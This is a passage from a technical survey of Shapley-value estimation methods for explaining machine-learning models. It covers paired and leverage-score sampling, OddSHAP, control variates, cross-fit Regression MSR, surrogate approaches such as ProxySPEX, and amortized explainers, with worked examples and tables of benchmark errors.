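Only the odd component affects the Shapley values. Take a coalition $S$ without feature $i$, and let $T$ contain every other feature that is not in $S$. Then $T\cup\{i\}$ is the complement of $S$, and $T$ is the complement of $S\cup\{i\}$. If $v$ is even, the marginal contribution of $i$ to $T$ is $v(S)-v(S\cup\{i\})$, the negative of its contribution to $S$. These contributions cancel because $S$ and $T$ have equal weight in the Shapley formula. Every even function therefore has Shapley values of zero, so by linearity any $v$ has the same Shapley values as $v_{\text{odd}}$.

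When each coalition is paired with its complement, the regression separates into one fit to the odd component and another to the even component, and errors in the even fit cannot affect the attributions. In the three-feature game, fitting $v(1)=4$ alone would give $\beta_1=4$. Fitting its complement, $v(2,3)=2$, would give $\beta_1=11$, because the coefficients must sum to 13. The best fit to both is the average, 7.5. The other pairs give 5.5 for feature 2 and 1.5 for feature 3. These values sum to 14.5 instead of 13, so the efficiency constraint lowers each by 0.5 and gives (7, 5, 1).

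Any two of the three pairs are enough for an estimate, which has a squared error of 1.5. The two pairs contain the same four coalitions as an order and its reverse, and the regression gives the same estimate as averaging over those two orders. Unbiased KernelSHAP has an expected squared error of 8.8 with the same four coalitions.

Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that an additive fit to complement pairs gives the same Shapley estimates as a fit that includes every two-way interaction. In general, if a paired fit includes all interactions up to an odd size, adding those of the next size doesn't change the estimates. This extends Mayer and Wüthrich's result that paired KernelSHAP is exact when no interaction involves more than two features.

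Pairing does not always help. Under the majority rule, $v(S^c)=1-v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, so the value of one coalition in a pair determines the value of the other, and half of the evaluations are redundant. Reversing an order of features brought no improvement for this model for the same reason.

### Fixed weights for repeated coalitions

KernelSHAP can draw the same coalition several times. It only has to evaluate the coalition once, but the coalition's weight in the regression is proportional to the number of draws. This weighting adds random variation unrelated to $v$.

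Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, replaced the number of draws with its expected value, given that the coalition appears at least once. If $p_S$ is the chance of drawing $S$ in a single draw and there are $L$ draws, the new weight is proportional to

$$\frac{p_S}{1-(1-p_S)^L}.$$

The denominator is the probability that $S$ is drawn at least once. With ten features and 100 draws, a one-feature coalition that enters the sample is drawn 2.3 times on average, and a five-feature coalition that does so is drawn about 1.0 times. Their kernel weights differ by a factor of 70. Applying those weights directly to the sampled coalitions would be a mistake, because the sampling already favours one-feature coalitions. Olsen and Jullum use a similar formula for complement pairs.

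They also examined version 0.46.0 of SHAP, a widely used Python library for these explanations. Its KernelSHAP program includes all coalitions of the smallest and largest sizes when the budget is large enough, then samples the rest in pairs, except, they found, for coalitions containing exactly half the features, which exist only when the number of features is even.

Olsen and Jullum fixed the missing pairs and added the new weights. They tested their method on simulated data with 10 and 20 features and on wine-quality data with 11, using the conditional rule for absent features. It reached the same accuracy as the SHAP library with 5 to 50 percent fewer coalitions. Some of this gain comes from the weights, because the pairing fix makes no difference on the wine data, which have an odd number of features.

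### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter changed the probabilities of drawing each coalition. KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their kernel weights, which is a reasonable heuristic but not one derived from the accuracy of the resulting fit. Leverage SHAP uses leverage scores, a standard measure of how important each row of data is to a regression. For a data matrix $X$, the leverage score of row $x_j$ is

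$$\ell_j=x_j\,(X^\top X)^{+}\,x_j^\top,$$

where $^+$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The score is the amount by which the fitted value for a row changes when its observed value rises by 1. A high score means that the other rows contain little of the same information.

Computing these scores normally requires the whole matrix, which here has $2^d-2$ rows. Musco and Witter found a formula that avoids this. Once the efficiency constraint is built into the regression, the row for $S$ is $\sqrt{k(|S|)}$ times a vector with $1-|S|/d$ for each feature in $S$ and $-|S|/d$ for each of the others. The squared length of that vector is $|S|(d-|S|)/d$, and the pseudoinverse multiplies it by $d$. The leverage score is therefore

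$$\ell_S=k(|S|)\,|S|\,(d-|S|)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{|S|}},$$

or one divided by the number of coalitions of that size. In the three-feature game, every intermediate coalition has a score of 1/3.

The scores of all coalitions of a given size sum to 1, so sampling in proportion to them means choosing a size uniformly from 1 to $d-1$ and then a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, the chance of drawing a coalition of 1 or 19 features is 10.5 percent, compared with about 30 percent in KernelSHAP.

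The full Leverage SHAP algorithm samples each coalition together with its complement and never uses a coalition twice. With 20 features and 800 evaluations, it takes all 40 coalitions of size 1 or 19 and an average of about 45 from each other size. The regression divides each coalition's kernel weight by the probability that the coalition is sampled. This weighting has the same form as Olsen and Jullum's correction, but their experiments did not include Leverage SHAP.

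### What the guarantee covers

Musco and Witter proved that Leverage SHAP's estimate $\hat\phi$ satisfies

$$L(\hat\phi)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,L(\phi)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, using an expected number of evaluations that grows in proportion to $d\ln(d/\delta)+d/(\varepsilon\delta)$. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, this is only slightly faster than linear growth in the number of features. They report that later work established finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP as well.

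The guarantee is about how well the attributions fit $v$, not directly about how close they are to the exact values. For any estimate that satisfies efficiency, the two are related by

$$\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2=d\,\bigl[L(\hat\phi)-L(\phi)\bigr]\le\varepsilon\,d\,L(\phi).$$

The bound is tight enough to be useful only if $L(\phi)$ is small, meaning $v$ is close to additive. In the three-feature game, the exact values have a loss of 9.17. The estimate (7.5, 5.5, 0) has a loss of 9.67, only 5.5 percent higher, but it assigns 0 to feature 3, whose Shapley value is 1.

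Musco and Witter found that the errors of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP both increased as they made games harder to fit with an additive function. They also showed that guaranteeing a limited percentage error for every feature is NP-hard. If $v$ is zero except possibly at one coalition, determining whether any Shapley value is nonzero requires determining whether that coalition exists.

The proof does not strictly apply to the released software, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance. Musco and Witter's version, in which these numbers are random, performed similarly in their experiments.

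### Where the improvement comes from

Musco and Witter tested these methods on tree ensembles for eight datasets, using TreeSHAP to compute the exact values. The table gives the mean errors with $10d$ evaluations for three of the datasets, measured by the same relative squared error as in the comparison by Witter and colleagues.

| Method | California (8 features) | Adult (12 features) | Communities |
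|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| KernelSHAP with pairs | 0.0007 | 0.0064 | 0.026 |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | 0.0030 | 0.0104 | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP without pairs | 0.0124 | 0.0425 | 0.067 |
| Leverage SHAP with repeated draws | 0.0006 | 0.0047 | 0.014 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.014 |

Pairing makes the largest difference. Avoiding repeats helps most on datasets with few features, where repeats are common. It makes almost no difference on Communities, which has many more features, and most of the remaining gain there comes from the new sampling probabilities.

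Across all datasets and budgets where neither method was exact, Leverage SHAP had on average half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. The gain was smaller on the four datasets with the most features, where Leverage SHAP's error was 49 to 75 percent of the library's. Part of the advantage on datasets with fewer features may come from the missing pairs that Olsen and Jullum found. The library did worse than simple paired KernelSHAP on California and Adult, which both have an even number of features.

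### OddSHAP

An additive fit with complement pairs already accounts for two-way interactions, but three-way interactions can still cause errors. OddSHAP, the method that Fumagalli and colleagues introduced, adds terms for the odd component of $v$ only. For each set of features $T$, it uses the function

$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|},$$

which is 1 if $S$ contains an even number of $T$'s members and −1 otherwise. When $T$ has an odd number of members, exactly one of $S$ and $S^c$ contains an even number of them, so $\chi_T$ is odd. When $T$ has an even number, $\chi_T$ is even and OddSHAP can leave it out.

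The Shapley values of these functions are easy to compute. If $|T|$ is odd, going from no features to all of them changes $\chi_T$ from 1 to −1. By symmetry, the members of $T$ share this change of −2 equally. If the fitted function gives $\chi_T$ the coefficient $c_T$, then

$$\hat\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

There are still too many possible terms to include them all. With 60 features, there are 34,220 three-way terms alone. OddSHAP therefore selects terms before fitting them:

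1. Sample complement pairs using the leverage-score probabilities, and evaluate $v$.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the sampled values, and find the odd-sized terms with the largest coefficients in the fitted trees.
3. Fit the one-feature terms and the selected larger ones by weighted regression with the efficiency constraint. The default is one term for every ten evaluations.
4. Compute the Shapley values of the fitted function.

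A poor selection of extra terms makes the estimate less accurate but does not prevent convergence. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the regression gives the exact Shapley values when it uses all coalitions, whichever extra terms it includes. If there are fewer than $10d$ evaluations, the program has too few to fit the one-feature terms at the default ratio, so it returns the Shapley values of the fitted trees instead.

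The OddSHAP experiments covered two neural networks and six tree ensembles. Each model had between 14 and 101 features, and 30 of its predictions were explained. Budgets ranged from $d+1$ to 20,000 evaluations, or to the total number of coalitions if that was smaller. The table shows the mean squared error of three other methods as a multiple of OddSHAP's, at a budget of roughly $100d$ evaluations. RegressionMSR, from Witter and colleagues, uses samples to correct a fitted surrogate.

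| Model or dataset | Features | Evaluations | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (text) | 14 | 1,440 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Estate | 15 | 1,722 | 10,400 | 667 | 25 |
| ViT16 (images) | 16 | 1,705 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 26 | 7.6 | 71 |
| IL60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | 81 | 16 | 6 |
| CG60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | 23 | 4 | 12 |
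| NHANES | 79 | 5,864 | 60 | 11 | 4 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 21 | 6 | 4 |

OddSHAP was more accurate than Leverage SHAP in every case, but less accurate than RegressionMSR on both neural networks. Its large gains on tree ensembles may not carry over to other models, particularly since OddSHAP also uses trees to select its terms. At low budgets, OddSHAP's accuracy was similar to that of RegressionMSR or Leverage SHAP.

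FFD-RD is a fixed-budget method that assumes no interactions among five or more features and needs a number of evaluations that grows with $d^2$. Its error was about one-seventh of OddSHAP's on the tree model for the Cancer data, but 35 and 41 times OddSHAP's on the two neural networks, where Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions among larger sets of features matter.

In a test that varied the number of terms with a fixed budget of 10,000 evaluations, using about 1,000 terms reduced the error to at most one-sixth of Leverage SHAP's on every model reported, and to one sixty-second on Cancer. Adding too many terms caused overfitting and made the estimates worse. Including even terms slightly reduced accuracy because they took the place of useful odd ones. Sampling without complement pairs was less accurate on every dataset.

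The running time of the extra regression grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, because the number of terms increases with the budget. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of terms when the budget is large. In timed tests where each evaluation took one millisecond, OddSHAP's performance relative to the other methods was still about the same as when only evaluations were counted.

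## Correcting a fitted surrogate with samples

KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP and OddSHAP all return the Shapley values of a fitted function, so errors in the fit carry over to the estimates. A program can instead use the fitted function as a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for $v$ whose own Shapley values are quick to compute exactly. It then uses sampled coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of the difference between $v$ and the surrogate, and adds the two results. If the surrogate is close to $v$, the sampling error is small.

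### Control variates

The idea comes from a general technique for making random estimates less variable. Suppose $\hat A$ is an unbiased estimate of an unknown quantity $A^*$. From the same random draws we also compute $\hat B$, an unbiased estimate of a quantity $B^*$ that we already know. The gap $\hat B - B^*$ is the error that these draws caused in $\hat B$, and if the two estimates tend to err together, we can use it to correct $\hat A$:

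$$\tilde A = \hat A - c\,(\hat B - B^*).$$

The gap is zero on average, so $\tilde A$ is unbiased for any fixed $c$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde A) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat A) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat A,\hat B) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat B),$$

which is smallest at

$$c^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat A,\hat B)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat B)}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\tilde A) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat A).$$

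Here $\rho$ is the correlation between $\hat A$ and $\hat B$. A correlation of 0.5 removes only 25 percent of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81 percent.

For Shapley values, $A^*$ is a feature's value under the model and $B^*$ is its value under the surrogate. In the three-feature game, one possible surrogate adds 4 if feature 1 is present, 2 if feature 2 is present, and another 4 if both are. Its exact Shapley values are (6, 4, 0). Across random orders, feature 1's contribution to $v$ has a variance of 10. Its contribution to the surrogate is 4 if it comes before feature 2 and 8 if it comes after, so the variance is 4. The covariance is 6, so $c^* = 1.5$ and $\rho^2 = 0.9$, and the correction reduces the variance from 10 to 1.

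Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, applied this technique to Shapley values. Their method, ControlSHAP, uses a Taylor expansion of the model around the input as the surrogate. For the marginal rule, they use a second-order expansion. If $g$ is the model, $\mu$ holds the feature means and $C_{jk}$ is the covariance of features $j$ and $k$, the expansion's Shapley values are

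$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}(x_j-\mu_j) - \frac12 (x_j-\mu_j)\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(x_k-\mu_k) - \frac12\sum_k C_{jk}\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}.$$

With a single feature and $g(x)=x^2$, this comes to $x^2-\mu^2-C$, the prediction minus the average prediction, as efficiency requires.

For the conditional rule, Goldwasser and Hooker treat the features as jointly normal and use a first-order expansion. Computing the expansion's exact Shapley values still requires a sum with exponentially many terms, but the sum does not depend on the input, so a program can approximate it once and reuse it for every prediction. Tree models have no useful derivatives, so for random forests they instead measure how much the output changes over large steps, such as one standard deviation of a feature.

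Both estimates must use the same coalitions to be correlated. The program also has to estimate $c^*$, usually from those same coalitions, which can introduce a small bias. For permutation sampling, it can compute the variance and covariance directly from the recorded contributions, but for KernelSHAP it has to approximate them. Goldwasser and Hooker found that resampling the coalitions worked about as well as using a least-squares formula, but splitting the coalitions into batches, as in KernelSHAP's stopping rule, occasionally gave badly wrong answers.

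They tested the method on one simulated and four public datasets. For each dataset and model, they explained 40 predictions 50 times each, with 1,000 coalitions per run. In some cases the variance between runs fell by as much as 90 percent for dozens of features, and feature rankings became more consistent. A 90 percent reduction is equivalent to taking ten times as many samples. By the formula above, it requires a correlation of about 0.95 between the model's estimate and the surrogate's.

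### Regression adjustment

Fixing $c = 1$ gives a simpler correction that also follows directly from the linearity axiom. For any surrogate $f$, we can write $v = f + (v-f)$, and therefore

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v-f).$$

The program computes $\phi_i(f)$ exactly and uses sampling only to estimate $\phi_i(v-f)$. This is called regression adjustment because $f$ usually comes from a regression on sampled coalitions. Fixing the coefficient at 1 avoids having to estimate it, but 1 may not be the best choice. In the example above, it leaves feature 1 with a variance of 2 instead of 1.

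How much a surrogate helps also depends on the sampling method. The table shows the expected squared error in the three-feature game for one random order and for maximum sample reuse (MSR) with two sampled coalitions. Both require two evaluations besides $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(D)$, and we assume the surrogate is available in advance.

| Surrogate | One random order | MSR, two coalitions |
|---|---|---|
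| None | 22 | 61 |
| Additive: 4, 2 and 0 for features 1, 2 and 3 | 22 | 6.7 |
| The same, plus 4 if features 1 and 2 are both present | 6 | 0 |

The additive surrogate makes no difference to permutation sampling. As *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes, a feature's marginal contribution to an additive function is constant, so the estimator subtracts the same number from each of that feature's sampled contributions and then adds it back. MSR does benefit, because subtracting even a rough additive fit makes the values it samples much smaller.

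When the surrogate includes the interaction, only the three-way term remains. A random order gives all of that term to the last feature, so the squared error is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. MSR is exact here because it samples only the six intermediate coalitions, and the remainder is zero for all of them.

If we pair an order with its reverse, the error is 1.5 with or without this surrogate, because pairing is exact for two-way interactions. The same limit applies to ControlSHAP under the marginal rule, because its second-order expansion has no interactions among three or more features. Paired sampling already gives the expansion's exact Shapley values, which leaves no error to use as a correction. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest combining their method with paired sampling, but in this setting adding ControlSHAP could only reduce the noise from sampling background rows.

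### Regression MSR

Witter and colleagues combine regression adjustment with maximum sample reuse in a method called Regression MSR. The main version has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ coalitions from a distribution $q$, evaluate $v$ for each, and divide them into $K$ equal parts.
2. For each part, fit a surrogate $f$ to the coalitions in all the other parts.
3. Compute the surrogate's exact Shapley values and correct them with the part that was left out.
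4. Average the $K$ corrected estimates.

If the omitted part contains the coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_m$, the corrected estimate is

$$\tilde\phi_i = \phi_i(f) + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \bigl[v(S_j)-f(S_j)\bigr]\,\frac{w_{|S_j|-1}\mathbf 1[i\in S_j]-w_{|S_j|}\mathbf 1[i\notin S_j]}{q(S_j)}.$$

This is the MSR formula with $v-f$ in place of $v$, so its variance depends on the squared residuals $[v(S)-f(S)]^2$ instead of $v(S)^2$.

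Linear MSR uses an additive surrogate, while Tree MSR uses gradient-boosted trees, which can represent interactions. These trees take as inputs indicators of which features are present, rather than the original features, so each leaf applies to coalitions that contain certain features and lack others. If a leaf has value $\ell$ and requires $a$ features to be present and $b$ to be absent, each required feature gets $\ell\,(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ and each excluded feature gets $-\ell\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. For example, a leaf worth 6 that applies when feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent gives 3 to feature 1 and −3 to feature 2. Summing these contributions over all leaves and trees gives the surrogate's exact Shapley values.

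The formula works for any rule that averages marginal contributions with weights depending on coalition size, not only the Shapley value. This matters because earlier regression methods had not outperformed sampling for most of the others.

### Why the fitting samples cause bias

A version that takes less computation fits one surrogate to all $n$ sampled coalitions and corrects it with the same coalitions. Witter and colleagues call this the all-samples version. It gives the exact answer if the sample contains every coalition, but it is biased for smaller samples because a fitted function is usually closer to $v$ on its training data than elsewhere. In the extreme case, the trees reproduce every sampled value, so the residuals and the correction are all zero, however wrong the surrogate is on unsampled coalitions.

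Using separate samples for fitting and correction, as in the four steps above, is called cross-fitting. Given the training coalitions, the surrogate $f$ is a fixed function, and the correction is an unbiased estimate of $\phi_i(v-f)$. Adding $\phi_i(f)$ gives $\phi_i(v)$ on average, even if the surrogate fits poorly. Dividing the sample into $K$ parts makes it possible to use every coalition for both fitting and correction, while correcting each surrogate only with coalitions it was not fitted to.

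This argument assumes that the program may draw the same coalition twice. The released software avoids repeats on datasets with fewer than 50 features, which introduces another source of bias. An omitted coalition is then never one used to fit the surrogate, so its residual tends to be larger than the average over all coalitions. The program therefore counts each training residual once and uses the omitted coalitions to represent only those outside the training set. With ten features, for example, there are 252 coalitions of five features. If the program draws 50 of them and omits 5 from training, the 45 training coalitions count once each and the 5 omitted ones represent the other 207, or 41.4 each.

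For an additive surrogate, the all-samples version turns out to be Leverage SHAP. The Shapley weights satisfy $s\,w_{s-1}=(d-s)\,w_s$, so the numerator in the correction equals

$$(w_{|S|-1}+w_{|S|})\left(\mathbf 1[i\in S]-\frac{|S|}{d}\right).$$

The term in parentheses is the entry for feature $i$ in Leverage SHAP's regression. For each feature, a least-squares fit makes the weighted sum of the residuals times these entries zero, so the correction is zero.

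In the three-feature game, for example, fitting the pairs {1}, {2, 3} and {2}, {1, 3} gives the attributions (7.5, 5.5, 0) and a residual of −3.5 for all four coalitions. For feature 1, the entries in parentheses are 2/3, −2/3, −1/3 and 1/3, which sum to zero, as do the entries for the other two features. The estimate still has a squared error of 1.5, but no correction based on these four coalitions can detect it.

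Cross-fitting matters much more for trees than for additive surrogates. Witter and colleagues compared cross-fitting with the all-samples version across 112 combinations of dataset and attribution rule, with $K = 10$. With trees, cross-fitting was more accurate in 90 combinations, and the all-samples error was typically 1.8 times as large. With additive surrogates, cross-fitting was more accurate in only 53. For Shapley values on the datasets with fewer than 30 features, the additive version's mean error was higher with cross-fitting (0.00077) than without it (0.00048). Removing a small bias helps little if it increases the variance. Cross-fitting also took 2.6 to 9.9 times as long with trees, because it fits ten surrogates instead of one. That may be acceptable when each evaluation of $v$ is slow, but Witter and colleagues recommend the all-samples version when running time matters most.

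### The error bound

For any attribution rule of this kind, Witter and colleagues proved that cross-fit Regression MSR is unbiased and that its error depends on how well the surrogates fit. Suppose $K\ge 2$ and the program draws at least $K^2d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ coalitions independently, with repeats allowed. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\tilde\phi-\phi\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\sum_S \bigl[v(S)-f_{\max}(S)\bigr]^2\,\frac{w_{|S|}^2\bigl(1-\frac{|S|}{d}\bigr)+w_{|S|-1}^2\frac{|S|}{d}}{q(S)},$$

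where $f_{\max}$ is the surrogate with the largest weighted error among the $K$. The distribution $q$ must give a positive probability to every coalition with a nonzero weight in this sum.

The proof first bounds the variance of each correction by $K/n$ times the weighted squared residuals of its surrogate. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives a bound for each part that fails with probability at most $\delta/K$. The bounds for all $K$ parts therefore hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, and so does the bound for their average.

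This suggests choosing $q(S)$ proportional to the square root of the numerator in the bound. The weighted error is then proportional to the expected loss used to fit the surrogate, so reducing that loss lowers the bound. Linear MSR for Shapley values uses Leverage SHAP's probabilities instead.

Unlike the guarantee for Leverage SHAP, this bound does not require $v$ to be close to additive. If every surrogate matches $v$ exactly, the right-hand side is zero even for a model with complicated interactions. But the theorem does not guarantee that a good surrogate exists or can be found, and its constants are conservative. With 20 features, ten parts, $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95 percent confidence, it requires 40,000 coalitions, while the main experiments used the equivalent of 800. The bound also gets worse as $K$ increases, although larger training sets may improve the surrogates in practice.

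The theorem does not fully cover the software, which also draws coalitions in complement pairs when computing Shapley values. The paired estimates are still unbiased, but Witter and colleagues do not claim the same variance bound for them.

### How much the correction helps

Witter and colleagues included both surrogates in their comparison on eight datasets, using neural networks for the four with fewer than 30 features and random forests for the others. The table gives the mean relative squared error, in millionths, with $40d$ evaluations.

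| Dataset | Features | Leverage SHAP | Linear MSR | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 543 | 829 | 17 |
| Forest Fires | 13 | 79 | 55 | 29 |
| Real Estate | 15 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Bike Sharing | 16 | 1,910 | 2,200 | 620 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 973 | 1,030 | 314 |
| Independent | 60 | 79 | 95 | 71 |
| NHANES | 79 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 0.03 |
| Communities | 101 | 65 | 59 | 26 |
| Mean | | 457 | 535 | 135 |

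Tree MSR's mean error was about 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Bike Sharing and Breast Cancer account for most of each mean, so the ratio for Leverage SHAP mainly reflects a threefold improvement on those two datasets. Leverage SHAP was more accurate on Real Estate, where both errors were tiny. On the other datasets, Tree MSR's improvement over Leverage SHAP ranged from about 10 percent on Independent to a factor of nearly 280 on NHANES.

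A tree surrogate has an obvious advantage when approximating a random forest. But Tree MSR also had the lowest error on three of the four neural networks, so its success does not depend entirely on that advantage. Linear MSR's mean error was 17 percent higher than Leverage SHAP's, which is unsurprising because the main difference between them is cross-fitting. In these tests, the benefit comes much more from modelling interactions than from removing bias.

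For other attribution rules, the gains were larger because the existing methods were weaker. On the datasets with at least 30 features, Tree MSR's mean error across 12 sets of weights was 390 times lower than the best earlier estimator's. It was also the most accurate method when Witter and colleagues added random noise to the values of $v$, especially when the noise was small.

However, tree surrogates need enough data to learn the interactions. Tree MSR was less accurate than KernelSHAP at the smallest budgets and usually overtook Leverage SHAP at larger ones. *First-Order Efficiency* gives the general reason, which is that a flexible surrogate can be unstable when fitted to few samples. An additive surrogate has only about one coefficient per feature, so it reaches its best fit quickly. Its error then levels off, while the tree surrogate's error keeps falling as the budget grows. The correction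 removes the bias of an unstable surrogate, but the surrogate's large residuals still add variance to the estimate.

### Surrogates without a correction

If evaluations are scarce, it can be better to accept some bias and use the surrogate's attributions directly. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for inputs with hundreds of features, such as the words of a film review. It masks random sets of words, fits boosted trees to the model's outputs, and converts the trees into a sum of the parity functions $\chi_T$ that OddSHAP also uses. It keeps only the largest terms (about 200 are usually enough) and can refit their coefficients to the sampled outputs. The Shapley values then follow from the same formula as in OddSHAP.

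ProxySPEX relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues found in language and image-captioning models. Across the sizes they examined, when a set of features had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80 percent, on average, of the subsets formed by removing one feature. Boosted trees are good at finding such interactions because they can build them up one split at a time. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX, an earlier method that does not use this pattern, with about one-tenth as many model evaluations. It did poorly on a synthetic function with ten random interactions of five features each and no smaller interactions.

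These tests measured how accurately the surrogate predicts the model's output on masked inputs, not how accurate the Shapley values are. ProxySPEX samples every coalition with equal probability, so with 100 features, nearly all sampled coalitions contain between 35 and 65 features. Shapley values give equal total weight to every coalition size, including sizes that are rare in the surrogate's training data. The surrogate may therefore score well on typical masked inputs and still produce large errors in the attributions.

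According to Witter and colleagues, ProxySPEX outperforms KernelSHAP with up to $5d$ evaluations but is less accurate at moderate and larger budgets. Because Tree MSR is less accurate than KernelSHAP at low budgets, they conclude that ProxySPEX is the better choice at those budgets. They infer this from separate comparisons with KernelSHAP, so the exact budget at which Tree MSR becomes better than ProxySPEX is unclear.

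Other methods also use tree surrogates without correcting them. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) applies TreeSHAP to boosted trees to divide credit among the people who contributed training data to an image generator. Its error analysis has a separate term for surrogate error, which covers the limits of the trees and the randomness of the sample used to fit them. *ShaplEIG* (2026) points out that such estimates are not guaranteed to approach the exact Shapley values as the sample grows unless the method also corrects the residuals.

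Correction is less reliable for interaction scores, which assign credit to sets of features instead of single ones. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), an MSR correction improved Shapley values but sometimes made interaction scores worse. With $d$ features, the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to $d^{k-1}$ for interactions among $k$ features. For 50 features, the bound is 2,500 times as large for a three-way interaction as for a single feature, so the noise from the correction can exceed the surrogate's own error.

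### Correcting averages over a population

Analysts often summarize a feature's importance by averaging its absolute or squared Shapley value over many inputs. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) developed confidence intervals for these averages in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. They explain the true average outcome for each input, $\mu_0(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$, which they have to estimate from data, whereas the rest of this section explains a particular trained model. They define the value function by the marginal rule.

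Averaging the squares of estimated Shapley values carries the estimates' errors into the result. If a feature's true value $\phi$ is 3 and the estimate $\hat\phi$ is 2.8, the square is 7.84 instead of 9. We can correct most of this error by adding $2\hat\phi$ times an unbiased estimate of $\phi-\hat\phi$. On average, this gives 7.84 + 2(2.8)(0.2) = 8.96, and the remaining error of 0.04 is the square of the original error of 0.2.

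The actual correction is more complicated because $\mu_0$ is also unknown. For the average of $|\phi_i(X)|^p$ with $p\ge2$, Whitehouse and colleagues take two independent observations, $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$, and compute

$$|\hat\phi_i(X)|^p + \hat\gamma(X)\bigl[\psi_i(X,X';\hat\mu)-\hat\phi_i(X)\bigr] + \hat\alpha(X')\bigl[Y'-\hat\mu(X')\bigr].$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the Shapley value calculated from the estimated outcome function $\hat\mu$, with absent features copied from $X'$. The function $\hat\gamma$ estimates the derivative of $|\phi_i|^p$, which is $2\phi_i$ when $p=2$. The term containing $\hat\gamma$ corrects errors in the estimated Shapley values, and the last term uses actual outcomes to correct errors in $\hat\mu$. The final estimate averages this expression over all pairs of observations in a sample separate from the one used to fit the four functions. The samples are kept separate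 for much the same reason as in cross-fitting.

The uncorrected average gives valid confidence intervals only if the error in the estimated Shapley values shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ observations, which is generally impossible. With the corrections, the error only has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, though the other estimated functions must meet similar conditions. With 10,000 observations, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1.

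Absolute values need an additional step because $|\phi|$ has no derivative at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace it with $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$, which is smooth at zero and almost equal to $|\phi|$ farther away. With $\beta = 10$, a Shapley value of 0.5 remains 0.5 to three decimal places, but 0.05 becomes 0.023. $\beta$ must grow with the sample size $n$ quickly enough to remove this distortion, but more slowly than $\sqrt n$ so that errors near zero stay small. The proof also limits how many inputs can have Shapley values very close to zero, although it allows any number to be exactly zero.

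If a feature has no effect for any input, the estimate's limiting variance is zero and the usual normal approximation fails. Setting a minimum variance keeps the interval valid but makes it wider than necessary for features with small effects. The method also requires that combining some features of one observation with the remaining features of another produces an input that could occur in the data. This requirement fails when one feature determines another, as date of birth determines age at a fixed survey date.

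## Training a model to predict Shapley values

Sampling, regression and surrogate methods all start again for each new input. If explaining one loan application takes 2,000 model evaluations, explaining the next takes another 2,000, even when the two applicants are nearly identical. Amortization avoids this by training a second model, usually a neural network, to predict all $d$ Shapley values from the input. Training takes many evaluations of the explained model, but afterwards each explanation takes a single pass through the network.

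We write $A(x)$ for the network's explanation of input $x$ and $T(x)$ for the target, the exact Shapley values.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose training takes as much computation as $C$ model evaluations, a sampling method takes $m$ evaluations per input, and one pass through the trained network takes as much as $a$ evaluations. Amortization is cheaper overall once the number of inputs exceeds

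$$n^* = \frac{C}{m-a}.$$

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to work out the computation needed for an image classifier with 196 features, each a small square patch of the image. KernelSHAP was run with 512 coalitions on each of 9,469 training images. Doing the same for the 1,962 validation images brings the total to about 5.9 million evaluations of the classifier. Fifty passes through the training data took as much computation as another 182.5 evaluations per training image, or 1.7 million in all. Training therefore takes computation equal to about 7.6 million evaluations, and each explanation takes the equivalent of about 1.2.

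With 196 features, KernelSHAP uses 2,440 evaluations per image by default, so the network saves computation overall after about 3,100 images. The network's explanations were about as accurate as KernelSHAP's with 20,000 evaluations. Compared with a sampler of that accuracy, the network saves computation after only about 380 images.

The calculation assumes that the explained model stays the same. If that model is retrained, the explainer needs retraining too. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to check the result. Covert and colleagues measured accuracy on 100 images, using a million coalitions for each, which took about 13 times as much computation as training.

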